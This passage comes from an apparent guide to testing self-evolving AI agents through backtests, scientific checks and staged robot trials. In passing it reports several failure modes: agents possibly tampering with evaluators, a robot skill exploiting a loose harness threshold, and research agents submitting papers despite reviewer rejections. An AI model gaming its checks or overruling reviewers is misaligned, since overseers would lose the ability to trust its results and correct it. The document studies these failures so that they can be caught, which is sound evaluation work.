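Even so, testing skills first has an advantage over removing harmful ones later. Deleting eight harmful skills after the decline recovered only about two points, because the agent had written later skills while it could see the harmful ones.

The right check depends on the skill. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes systems that run code in an isolated environment, use a model to review written procedures, prove that a skill obeys formal rules, or ask an engineer to approve it. A skill that passed its check may conflict with one the agent adds later. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), some systems therefore repeat the check as the skill library ages, or treat a new skill as provisional until results on recent tasks have stayed stable. The paper also recommends keeping the evidence used to accept each skill,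 so that someone can review the decision later.

### How to run a backtest

Trading agents are the clearest example of what a backtest requires, because markets leave precise records and small errors in the test produce false profits. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested whether five language models could profit by trading just before companies announced their earnings. The backtest covered 598 announcements by large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. These agents did not evolve, but a self-evolving agent needs the same steps, with some extra care on the first.

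The operator first freezes the candidate, as for any acceptance test. In a backtest, the agent's memory must also date from before the test period. If the shop's agent wrote a lesson in August about a courier strike in July, a backtest on July's complaints would reward it for hindsight. The operator can restore an older memory or test only on records from after the latest memory entry. The operator can also start from an old snapshot and let the agent learn from the records in order, revealing each outcome only on the day it became known. This tests how the agent learns, and the result doesn't apply directly to the version up for release.

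The next step is to set a cut-off for the agent's decision that leaves time to act on it. Many companies report before the stock market opens, so the opening price already reflects the news. Wang therefore made the agents decide a day earlier than might seem necessary, so that the order would go through before the announcement.

The operator then hides everything that became public after the cut-off. Wang used the minute of publication for headlines and the time of official acceptance for reports of share dealing by company insiders. A separate check of the saved inputs found nothing published after the cut-off. Leaks are easy to miss. *Agentic Trading* (2026) mentions moving averages centred on the decision day, which include prices from the following days, and texts written with hindsight. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that searching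 a document store with imprecise dates can return later information in answer to an earlier question. A forecasting agent has the same problem if it reads a web page published in March but revised in June, after its cut-off.

The next step is to subtract costs. Wang charged 0.05% for each purchase and each sale. After these costs, buying before every announcement beat the overall market by 0.18% per announcement. At three times these costs, it lost 0.02%. For a service agent, the costs would include refunds, model charges and the time staff spend correcting mistakes.

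Last, the operator runs a simple baseline on the same records. Wang's agents reasoned about expectations, competitors' results and insider dealing, but they mostly bought. GPT-5.6 Luna bought in 97% of its trades. None of the agents did significantly better than buying every time. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, earned 0.22% per announcement using the same numbers but no text.

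These agents would have looked skilful if they had been tested without the baseline and on records from 2020 alone. Buying every time earned 0.71% per announcement that year and lost 0.33% in 2026. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a method for evaluating agents in finance, cites evidence that short test periods overstate the value of strategies based on language models. The records should cover good and bad conditions, which for the shop might mean a quiet spring and the weeks before Christmas.

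### When the model learned the outcome in training

Even when later documents are hidden, a model may remember outcomes from its training data. A model trained on text from 2023 may have read how a company's shares moved in 2022. Wang measured this by giving models only a company's stock symbol and the dates. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted whether the share would beat the market for 59.2% of announcements before its training cut-off and 53.3% of those after it. Always guessing that the share would beat the market would have been right about 52% of the time, so the model seems to do little better than that when it can't rely on memory.

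*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) points out that comparing results before and after a model's knowledge cut-off cannot by itself separate leaked knowledge from skill. The two periods also differ in other ways, as 2020 and 2026 do. The cut-off date may also be uncertain, because *FINCOSMOS* reports that a model's knowledge can end months before the date its vendor states.

Hiding companies' identities lets testers compare an agent's results on the same events with and without names. Wang gave each company an alias, removed names and dates, and rescaled share prices to start at 100. Among the models that ran on every announcement, 4 of the 28 versions predicted the direction significantly better than chance, and all four had seen the company's name. A Gemini-based agent that saw names earned 0.33% per announcement before its training cut-off and lost 0.26% after it.

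A model may recognise a famous event even when its name is masked, and masking may remove information that the model could legitimately use. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a system of agents for managing investments, combines several protections but does not claim that they remove the bias.

The cleanest evidence comes from events after the training cut-off of every model involved, including any model that acts as judge, but there are seldom enough of these events. Wang had 75 such announcements, and an agent would have needed to call more than 62.7% of them correctly to be distinguishable from chance. Private records, such as the shop's old disputes, are safer than public ones because the model has probably never seen them, unless the agent trains its own weights on them.

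### When the operator tried many strategies

Because a backtest is quick to repeat, developers may be tempted to keep adjusting the agent and rerunning the test until a version passes by chance. Wang tested 34 combinations of model, inputs and masking. Four produced returns that were statistically significant at the usual threshold after adjustment for general market movements, but all four were given the companies' names, and no agent beat the baselines once Wang corrected for the number of comparisons. Reporting only one of the four, such as the agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that earned 0.14% per announcement, would have made a chance result look like a discovery.

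A self-evolving agent automates this search when it uses backtest scores to select its updates. The error budgets described earlier apply here too. Fresh test data are harder to obtain than in software because there is only one historical record of a year like 2020. The usual solution is to set aside the most recent records, hide their results from the agent, and use them only once.

### When the recorded world does not react

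Old records show what followed the decisions that people or earlier agents made, but not how anyone would have responded to the candidate. Wang's simulated orders went through at the recorded opening price, which is reasonable for small trades, but a large order would have moved that price. Similarly, old disputes wouldn't contain the extra claims that the shop's generous refund rule may attract.

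For single decisions, a statistical method can fill part of the gap. Suppose the shop's incumbent answers complaints about lost parcels with either a refund or a replacement, and the shop counts a complaint as settled if the customer does not write again. A candidate would offer more replacements. For a customer who received a refund, the shop cannot know what a replacement would have done. But if the incumbent chose at random with known probabilities, the shop can count each case more or less heavily to imitate the candidate's choices. Statisticians call this importance weighting:

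estimated result = average of (candidate's probability of the recorded choice ÷ incumbent's probability of that choice) × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the complaint was settled and 0 if it wasn't. With 1,000 past complaints, the calculation might look like this:

| Recorded choice | Cases | Settled | Incumbent's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight | Settled × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
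| Refund | 800 | 480 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 240 |
| Replacement | 200 | 160 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 480 |

The incumbent settled 640 of the 1,000 complaints, or 64%. The estimate for the candidate is (240 + 480) ÷ 1,000, or 72%.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the incumbent rarely made the choices the candidate makes often. If the incumbent had offered replacements in only 1% of cases, each of those roughly ten cases would have a weight of 60, and a different outcome for one customer would move the estimate by six points. A common measure of how much information the weighted cases contain is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It gives 500 for the table above but only about 28 when replacements make up 1% of the 1,000 cases. If the candidate offers something the incumbent never did, such as store credit, the records contain no information about it.

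The probabilities must also reflect how each decision was actually made. If staff chose who got a replacement and tended to pick patient customers, replacements will look better than they are, and weighting by overall percentages won't correct that. The method also doesn't suit free text, because two agents will almost never write exactly the same letter, so the operator has to reduce the decision to a few options.

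Long tasks cause a further problem because the weights multiply across choices. If the candidate is twice as likely as the incumbent to make each of ten recorded choices, that conversation gets a weight of 1,024 and may outweigh all the others. The method also still assumes that the surroundings stay the same, so it cannot show that the warehouse will run out of replacements.

### What a passed backtest permits

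A good result justifies another test under live conditions, usually in shadow mode or as a small trial. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* cites arguments that profits in a backtest are not evidence for deployment until the tester has ruled out biases such as leaked outcomes. Shadow mode prevents such leaks for trading and forecasting agents, because they decide before the outcome is published. Shadow mode cannot show how customers respond to an offer they never receive, so the shop would need a small live trial with a cap on payouts. If the shop assigns refunds and replacements at random during the trial and records the probability of each assignment, it can use those records to estimate how later candidates would perform.

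Leaked outcomes and repeated attempts usually inflate a candidate's replay and backtest scores, so a candidate that still fails to beat a simple rule is seldom worth a live trial. The exception is when conditions have changed so much that the old records no longer resemble the work it would do.

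## How to test agents that do science with experiments and expert review

A backtest needs records that contain the answer. An agent that does science works on questions nobody has answered yet, so its operator has to check the findings in another way. There are five common kinds of check:

| Check | Example of a claim | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof, which a computer verifies line by line | This equation has no whole-number solutions | Every step follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what mathematicians had in mind, and whether anyone needs it |
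| Computable objective | These 26 circles fit in the square with a larger total radius than any known arrangement | The number is right | Whether a better arrangement exists |
| Prediction on unseen data | This model predicts which compounds damage the liver | It works on compounds like those in the test | Other kinds of compound, and the reason it works |
| Laboratory experiment | Blocking this protein slows tumour growth | The effect occurred in these samples | Other laboratories, and patients |
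| Expert judgement | This paper answers an important question | Qualified people find it convincing | Whether other experts would agree |

The table orders the checks from least to most dependent on human judgement. This order doesn't reflect importance, since a computer can verify a proof of a trivial result. Many findings need several checks. For example, a drug candidate may need a prediction, then an experiment, then review by an expert who knows of earlier attempts by other companies.

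### A true finding and a better scientist

None of these checks shows by itself that a self-evolving agent has improved. Suppose a laboratory's agent proposes ten compounds in March, and one works. The agent then rewrites its memory and proposes a hundred in April, and five work. The agent has produced more true findings, but its success rate has halved. To judge the update, the laboratory would have to give the old and updated versions of the agent the same new questions and the same budget, and count the findings from each that pass the check.

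Even a nearly perfect check of a result doesn't show whether the agent that produced it has improved. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a population of programs, then builds on the programs that an automatic evaluator scores highest. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needs 49. Anyone can confirm this by working through the algebra. But only the programs improve during a run. The language model that writes them stays the same, so the result is not evidence that AlphaEvolve became a better mathematician.

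When the objective is exact, as in arranging circles, the agent can try as often as it likes without luck inflating its best score. If it were choosing among a thousand predictive models, the best one would lead partly because of luck. The main danger with an exact objective is tampering. *EUREKAGENT* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) keeps the evaluator outside the agents' workspace, so the agents can submit a solution and receive a score but cannot read the evaluator or edit the official results. For the problem with 26 circles, the system raised the total from 2.635986, the best earlier result by an AI system, to 2.635999, for $11 in model charges. Because such differences are so small, the operator should also declare how much overlap between circles the evaluator will tolerate from rounding.

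### Predictions on unseen data: ADMET-EvO

Most scientific scores are noisier. ADMET-EvO is an agent that builds models to predict a drug's absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity (ADMET). For each task, it looks for a recipe, meaning a combination of training data, numerical description of molecules and model type. It changes one of these at a time and compares the result with an otherwise identical control.

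Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ADMET-EvO*, let the language model propose experiments but not judge them. Fixed programs run each experiment and decide what it supports. A recipe passes through four gates:

1. Before the agent adds outside data, a program removes molecules that match or closely resemble protected ones, and rejects the whole file if the overlap is large.
2. A change counts as supported if it improves the average validation result by more than 0.005, and as rejected if it worsens it by more than 0.005. Anything in between is inconclusive. The agent keeps all three kinds of verdict in a log designed to reveal later alterations.
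3. The system saves the complete recipe with a digital fingerprint before it loads the test data.
4. It retrains the locked recipe with at least five random starting points and scores it on the test data. Nobody may then use those scores to choose a different recipe.

The second gate is weaker than it looks if the same 0.005 applies to every raw measure. On a score from 0 to 1, it is half a percentage point. For predicting how much of a drug binds to proteins in the blood, where the final model's average error was 7.3, it would be less than a thousandth of that error.

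The later gates make up for some of this, because gains shrank on the test data. When the agent changed how it described molecules, the median gain fell from 9.6% in validation to 5.7% on the test. When it added training data, the average gain fell from 3.5% in development to 0.6% on the test.

ADMET-EvO scored 96.77 across the 22 tasks and the runner-up scored 96.64, where 100 would mean matching the best known result on every task. That lead is too small to mean much, but matching the best specialised models on such varied tasks is a good result.

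Zhou and colleagues also asked whether the agent could find recipes that were quicker to run without being much worse. Testing this calls for a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that testers agree in advance to accept in return for another benefit. The new version passes if the evidence rules out a loss larger than the margin. With a margin of one point, a version passes if its loss is probably between zero and 0.7 points. It fails if the loss could be as large as three points, even if the test finds no significant difference. Small, noisy tests often find no significant difference, so that result alone is not evidence that two versions are equally good.

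The time needed to fit the selected recipes fell by 72.2%, from 2.25 hours to 0.62, and 20 of the 22 tasks stayed within the preset margin. The two that missed it concerned which drugs enter the brain and which ones a particular liver enzyme breaks down. The saving does not include the time spent searching for the recipes. The main text does not give the size of the margin. An operator who copies the method should publish it, because almost any recipe would pass with a wide enough margin.

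In another experiment, the agent defined 43 new toxicity tasks and beat the best of six standard models on every one. However, Zhou and colleagues included only tasks on which the agent had gained, so this is not a success rate. The benchmark results also compare recipes with each other, so they don't show whether the agent itself improved as its log grew. Running new tasks with and without the log would test this, and the same test applies to any other agent's memory.

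### Which evidence may change an agent's principles

A scientific agent may store general principles as well as results, and a false principle can distort every later experiment. Suppose an agent that searches for superconductors gets a surprisingly high reading from one material. It may have found a new mechanism, or the thermometer may be faulty. In Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE-PIEVO*, the surprise is measured as follows:

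anomaly score = |observed result − predicted result| ÷ expected size of the prediction error

A faulty thermometer and a real discovery can have the same score. But the errors they lead to are not equally bad, since a false principle misdirects the search while a missed discovery only delays it. In the paper's model, the agent should revise a principle only if the probability of a real mechanism exceeds this threshold:

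cost of a false revision ÷ (cost of a false revision + cost of a missed mechanism)

If a false revision is 19 times as costly, the agent needs to be at least 95% sure. It can't calculate that probability directly, so Triage-PiEvo sets an unexpected result aside and puts it through three checks:

| Check | In the superconductor example | What a pass allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the measurement in the same way | Measure the same sample with the same thermometer | The agent may use the result to choose its next experiments |
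| Measure through an independent channel | Measure the sample with another thermometer | The agent may propose a principle, on a provisional basis |
| Test on held-out cases with an independent evaluator | Measure new materials to which the principle should apply | The result counts towards accepting the principle |

The agent accepts a principle once it has enough supporting results from the third check and none that contradict it. If even one later result contradicts the principle, the agent retracts it and any others derived from it.

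The experiments used computer evaluators instead of real instruments. In tests with planted faults, versions without the gate accepted all of the bad evidence, while Triage-PiEvo accepted none and still found every planted mechanism. Those mechanisms had large effects, which made them easier to recognise. On ordinary tasks, 4.8% of revisions were false and the agent recognised 92.4% of real mechanisms. False revisions rose to 34.5% without the held-out check, and to 45.8% when the agent treated a repeat from the same source as independent confirmation. Repeating a measurement is the easiest check to automate but, judging by these results, a poor substitute for held-out checks and independent confirmation.

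The gate can keep errors out of memory, but the agent still needs good ideas, and there is less evidence that the gate leads to better discoveries. With a budget of only eight trials, the full system reached 66.0% of a published reference value, compared with 62.7% without the gate. But adding the gate to the older agent without the new search method lowered its score from 64.8% to 60.6%.

### Fixing the question before seeing the outcome

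*DoAtlas-2* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests chains of cause and effect in human health, such as whether fat around the waist raises blood pressure and so stiffens the arteries. The data come from the Human Phenotype Project, a long-term study of volunteers in Israel. Before the system sees the outcomes, it must specify each study in full, including the population, the time between measurements, the assumptions that would justify a causal reading, and the estimand, which is the exact quantity it will estimate.

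They examined a chain from waist-to-hip ratio through inflammation and blood pressure to stiff arteries. The strength of the chain was 0.0122 after adjustment for age and sex, and 0.0020 after further adjustment for body mass index and smoking. An agent that saw both figures before choosing its method could report either a clear pathway or almost none, so the estimand has to be chosen first.

DoAtlas-2 also records its failures. It classified 200 individual links, such as the one from body weight to blood pressure, with 81 supported, two challenged and 117 unresolved. The ratio of 81 to two does not measure accuracy, because where earlier literature had not addressed a link or was divided on it, a clear effect in either direction counted as support. This was the case for 65 of the 81 supported links.

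Deciding the analysis in advance prevents an agent from picking a convenient result, but the data are observational, so something nobody measured may still explain an association. Later rounds also reuse the volunteers whose results prompted the questions, a form of the test-set reuse described earlier. That is less of a worry for several routes from metabolism through blood pressure to the arteries, which held up in a separate group of 912 adults and had estimates with the same sign in another group of 879.

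The system's three rounds also don't show whether it got better at science. In quick screening tests, 49% of questions received support in the first round, 74% in the second and 43% in the third. The second round built only on questions that had received support in the first, which probably made it easier, and the third moved on to new diseases. A fair comparison would have the first and latest versions propose questions within the same field and test both sets on people whose data neither version had used.

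### Laboratory experiments

Some causal questions can be settled only by intervening. OriGene, a self-evolving system of agents described in 2025, proposes proteins that new drugs could target. It suggested GPR160 for liver cancer and ARG2 for colorectal cancer. Its developers tested both on tissue grown or cut from patients' tumours and reported anti-tumour activity for each.

An experiment of this kind is stronger evidence for a target than any score on a set of biology questions, because the tumour's response doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent's reasoning is. But it doesn't show that a drug would help patients, which takes clinical trials. Two successes also aren't enough to tell whether OriGene's updates improved its choices. To find out, a laboratory would need to test targets from an earlier and a later version without knowing which version chose them, and report the ones that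 failed.

Experiments take so long that few operators could run them for every update. It is more practical to screen updates on past or simulated experiments and reserve the laboratory for occasional comparisons between versions several updates apart.

### When the original researchers grade the agent

Some research has no score to check, because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other about detecting changes in the data given to a prediction model. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' original authors graded the results.

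Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 means strong acceptance.

The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. The system's built-in reviewer did not accept any draft in about fifteen rounds of revision.

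That reviewer found many of the same flaws as the human experts, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them among minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. An operator needs to test an AI reviewer on good work too before using it as a verifier.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar failures in a run on one of the questions, but later models may do better. The agents did not evolve between tasks, so the study measures the quality of their research, not the value of an update. To evaluate an update with this method, the incumbent and candidate could each write a paper on the same unpublished question, and the original researchers could grade both without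 knowing which agent wrote which.

### How far reviewers agree

Even qualified reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. For example, if each committee accepts about 25 papers in 100 and only 12 or 13 of them are the same, the committees disagree on about 25 papers.

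One accepted paper is therefore weak evidence that an agent is a good scientist, particularly if the agent can produce many papers. Enough submissions will get a poor paper accepted, just as enough tests will let a useless update pass. If each poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 independent submissions have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, so an operator should also report the number of submissions.

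### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics ought to be easier to check, and part of it is. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. Some came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The support for different parts of the release varied widely:

| Part of the release | Support | What readers still had to judge |
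| --- | --- | --- |
| Main results with a Lean proof, about 42% | A computer had checked the steps | Whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether it is new and why it matters |
| Main results without one | A written argument | All of that, and whether the argument is correct |
| 14 manuscripts that OpenAI revised within days | A corrected version | Whether the corrections are enough |
| Three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew after a day | None for the withdrawn arguments | Whether anyone can repair them |

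The 42% comes from Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which is dated 29 November and cites OpenAI's repository. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about half of the results appeared without full verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* notes that even after a result is verified in Lean, independent mathematicians still have to assess its assumptions and significance.

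The three withdrawals came from a single wrong sign. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on that argument. OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the mistake, while Infobae credits outside experts.

Checking the rest is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, that he considered seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it in the bin. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each manuscript took three working days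 to check, one specialist would need more than nine years to check all 722.

A success rate is also hard to calculate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Dividing 372 by 4,000 would be misleading, because a family may address several problems and OpenAI may have left out smaller successes. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that the company gave the cost of each success but not the number of failed attempts.

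A correct proof may not be new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found the solutions in existing literature. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the site's owner didn't know of a solution. The literature search was useful, but an evaluation that counted its results as ten discoveries would have rewarded the ability to find existing proofs instead of the ability to produce new ones.

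The 4,000 problems could also help show whether OpenAI's model has become better at mathematics, if an earlier model attempted them all with the same computing budget.

### A review protocol

Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example wants to know whether its agent's latest update has improved the compounds the agent proposes. Before testing the old and new versions, the laboratory fixes a list of 20 questions that neither has seen and requires both to answer all of them. It also sets the budget and the number of proposals it can review. If either version writes more, the laboratory reviews a random sample instead of letting the agent choose its best work.

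The reviewers should not know which version of the agent wrote a proposal. The laboratory puts all proposals in the same format, removes version names and shuffles them. It also adds a few unpublished proposals whose outcomes it already knows, half of them successes and half failures. A human or AI reviewer who cannot tell the successes from the failures is unlikely to judge the rest well. Two reviewers score each proposal separately before they discuss it, and the laboratory decides beforehand what happens if they disagree. This rule helps prevent the laboratory from simply favouring the kinder verdict. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for example, gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers.

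Every proposal also needs a record of its origin, including the agent version, the data and papers used, and any human help. Human help can be easy to miss. For example, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions that people edited one of the best-known results for readability. A separate search for earlier solutions should come before anyone calls a result new.

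Someone other than the agent then repeats the analysis from the saved code and data. For the findings that matter most, a second team repeats the experiment with new samples. Running the same code again is not enough. Kirgis and colleagues' agents supplied a script that reproduced all their results, but the script used the same poorly chosen data.

The laboratory reports the result for all 20 questions, including those on which a version found nothing or the experiment failed. It compares the two versions on the share of their proposals that pass review and replication. It also keeps the failures in the agent's memory, marked as failures, so that later versions do not spend money repeating them.

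Finally, the reviewers need the authority to reject a finding or the whole update, and the agent must not be able to overrule them. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could read every rejection and submit the paper anyway. In the laboratory, only findings that reviewers have accepted enter the agent's store of principles. Each accepted finding links to the findings it depends on, so if a reviewer later discovers a wrong sign in one, the laboratory can withdraw everything built on it and check whether any update relied on it.

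## How to test updates to robots in simulation and in the physical world

Because a robot's operators can't undo a collision, they first try new skills where mistakes do no damage, then introduce physical testing step by step.

Suppose a canteen robot unloads a dishwasher. Its gripper has cracked several glasses, so its agent writes a skill that grips them more gently. The skill could go through four stages:

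| Stage | What is real | What the operator learns | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Nothing | Whether the skill works in thousands of arrangements of glasses, and whether it breaks older skills | Wet glass, worn gripper pads and anything else nobody modelled |
| Hardware-in-the-loop testing | The robot's control computer and perhaps a few other parts, connected to a simulated kitchen | Whether commands arrive on time and the parts respond as the simulator assumes | Contact between the moving robot and real glasses |
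| Supervised physical trials | The whole robot, with a person at the stop button | Whether the grip holds real glasses, and how it fails | Long shifts, unusual glasses and people who walk past without warning |
| Limited operation | Real work, restricted to a few tasks, hours or places | Rare failures, and wear over weeks | Every task and place that the operator has not yet allowed |

The simulator's omissions matter for this skill, because a grip that is firm enough for a dry glass may drop a wet one.

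### When accepted changes do not add up

The operator has to know that an update improves the robot in simulation before asking whether the gain will carry over to hardware. The simulated kitchen robot mentioned earlier never completed its target task in 123 rounds. It comes from *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), in which coding agents wrote and revised the robot's skills. The task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from the counter to the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps.

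When a step failed, an agent proposed a change to the skill. The change had to fix the recorded failure in a replay, then pass a comparison with the old version in fresh scenes and on a held-out task. Fifty-seven changes passed these tests. The robot failed all 486 attempts at the fridge task.

Wang concludes that the agents were rarely the bottleneck and blames three things around them, including the robot's vision. Its image models could find shelves but could not identify the top one. The agents could edit code but could not change what those models recognized, so they wrote geometric rules instead. The rules grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds, yet in the last twenty rounds the robot still never found the shelf in three of the four fridge scenes. A vision-language model, which interprets an image together with a written question, found the right shelf in all four recorded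 views that Wang tried. The agents installed such models only after a human suggested it, and the robot's skills never called them.

The second cause was the length of the task. Wang expresses the effect of improving one step as follows:

gain in task success = chance of reaching the step × improvement in the step × chance of completing the rest

If the canteen robot reaches the glass in 10% of attempts and, after gripping it, completes the remaining steps 20% of the time, raising the grip's success rate from 50% to 80% adds only 0.6 percentage points to the success rate of the whole task. The grip is also hard to test, because the robot will try it only about five times in 50 attempts at the task. In Wang's later rounds, 57% of fridge attempts failed at the first step and under 1% passed five steps. Almost all the evidence was about the first step, and 51 of the 57 accepted changes concerned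 perception. One improved grasp did better in repeated comparisons in unseen scenes, but none of the next 60 attempts at any task succeeded.

The third cause was the harness used to judge the changes. For a long time, it counted an object as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the arm's base. The approach skill learned to park the robot almost exactly that far away, and the arm then could not reach the object to grasp it. The tests also reused the same few scenes. Over one stretch of rounds, 22 changes passed without winning or losing any comparisons in fresh scenes, so there was evidence only that they could fix failures the agent had already seen. People made 113 repairs to the harness, about two for every accepted change.

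Wang inferred the three causes from the records of one run in one simulated kitchen. The run had no control group, so the effects of these causes were not measured. Wang also proposes untested remedies, such as starting some trials just before the changed step. For the canteen robot, half the trials could start with the gripper beside a glass to measure the grip, and half could start with the dishwasher closed to show whether the changed grip helps with the whole task.

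The operator should record each step as well as the final result. Wang's robot sometimes succeeded at an easier task, putting an object in the sink, but an earlier step had failed in 9 of its 14 successes. In most of those 9, the robot had dropped the object and it happened to land in the sink.

### A check before release and a rollback after it

When a new version of a skill does well in simulation, developers still need a rule for deciding whether it replaces the old one. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, compared three such rules using two simulated robot arms that learn to put a peg into a hole. They ran each rule four times. In each run they damaged three newly trained versions by adding random noise to their weights, for a total of twelve damaged versions per rule.

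| Release rule | How it works | What happened to the 12 damaged versions | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | Every new version goes into use | All went into use, and the average score fell by 14.5% | No extra trials |
| Gate | The candidate and the incumbent each make 30 fresh attempts, and the candidate goes into use if its score is no more than 10% lower | The gate rejected all 12 | 60 extra attempts per round, and the rejection of 22.5% of undamaged versions |
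| Rollback | Every new version goes into use, and the previous one returns if the score falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds | The rule reversed nine and missed three | An average fall of 17.6% before any reversal |

The gate rejected every damaged version, but this was an easy test, because the damage lowered scores by 16% to 36% and the gate was set to reject any drop over 10%. The share of undamaged versions it rejected is more informative, though it varied from none in two runs to half in another. Some of those rejections may have been right, since ordinary training can also make a skill worse.

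Rollback missed three damaged versions, all in the same run, where the drops in score stayed within the 15% that the rule tolerates. Because all three misses came from one run, Qin and colleagues warn that the twelve cases amount to four run-level observations, not twelve independent trials.

A gate and a rollback catch different failures because the gate tests a skill before anyone relies on it, while the rollback responds to problems in use. The gate can only catch failures that occur under its test conditions. If the canteen tests with dry glasses, a grip that drops wet ones will pass its gate. The rollback can respond to that failure because the glasses in use are wet, but only after some have broken. Conversely, a new version that scores 12% lower would fail this gate without triggering this rollback.

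Both rules can miss a rare but serious accident, because it may hardly change the average score. They also compare the new version only with recent ones, so they would miss the slow decline that Lonkar's comparison with a fixed earlier version is meant to reveal.

Skills that work separately can also undo each other's work. In another part of the study, four policies took turns controlling the arms on a fixed timetable. They often inserted the peg, then lost it after the next policy took over. Success rose from 3.3% to 26.7% when the policy that had inserted the peg stayed in control. The gate should therefore test a new skill together with the skills that run before and after it.

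### Whether the new skill fits the rest of the robot

A skill can score well and still rely on something that the robot doesn't provide. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, a paper by much the same team, propose four compatibility checks before a new version takes control:

| Check | What it asks | How the gentle grip could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface | Can the existing planner still call the skill? | The skill needs the weight of the glass, which the planner does not supply |
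| Policy | Do the current safety rules cover everything the skill may do? | It swings the arm over the aisle, where no rule limits its speed |
| Behavioural | Does the skill stay within expected limits while it runs? | It retries a failed grip twenty times |
| Recovery | Can the robot still stop safely or return to the old version? | It stops with a glass in the gripper, and the old skill can only start with an empty one |

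Whether an operator approves an update depends on where the robot will run it. The operator may approve a version for simulation but refuse the same version for a room that the robot shares with people.

A candidate that passes the first checks runs in isolation and then in shadow mode. An online shop can run two versions of its software side by side, but two versions of a robot skill can't move the same arm at once, so the shadow version runs in a parallel simulator. This makes shadow mode a weaker test for robots than for software, because the simulator can miss physical failures such as a wet glass slipping from the gripper.

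The team tested the process only in simulation, with six rounds of upgrades and 15 random starting points. When new versions replaced old ones immediately, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. Under the staged process, it completed 67.4% with no unsafe activations. Shadow mode exposed 40% of the regressions that isolated tests alone had missed or would have missed. Rollback worked in 79.8% of the cases where a skill's behaviour drifted after activation.

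These figures depend on the faults tested. The test upgrades had faults of the four kinds that the checks look for, so the absence of unsafe activations is weak evidence that the checks would catch other kinds. An operator of a physical robot also needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on rollback.

### Real parts in a simulated world

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the robot's own control computer receives simulated camera images and joint readings, and its commands move a simulated arm. Engineers can then replace simulated parts with real ones. For the canteen robot, they might close the real gripper on a force gauge to measure how hard the "gentle" grip squeezes.

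These tests reveal timing errors that can go unnoticed when a simulator waits for the software to finish each calculation. If the robot's vision software takes 0.3 seconds to process an image and its arm moves at half a metre per second, the arm travels 15 centimetres before the robot can react to what it saw. Engineers can also disconnect a camera, delay a message or press the emergency stop while no real arm is moving.

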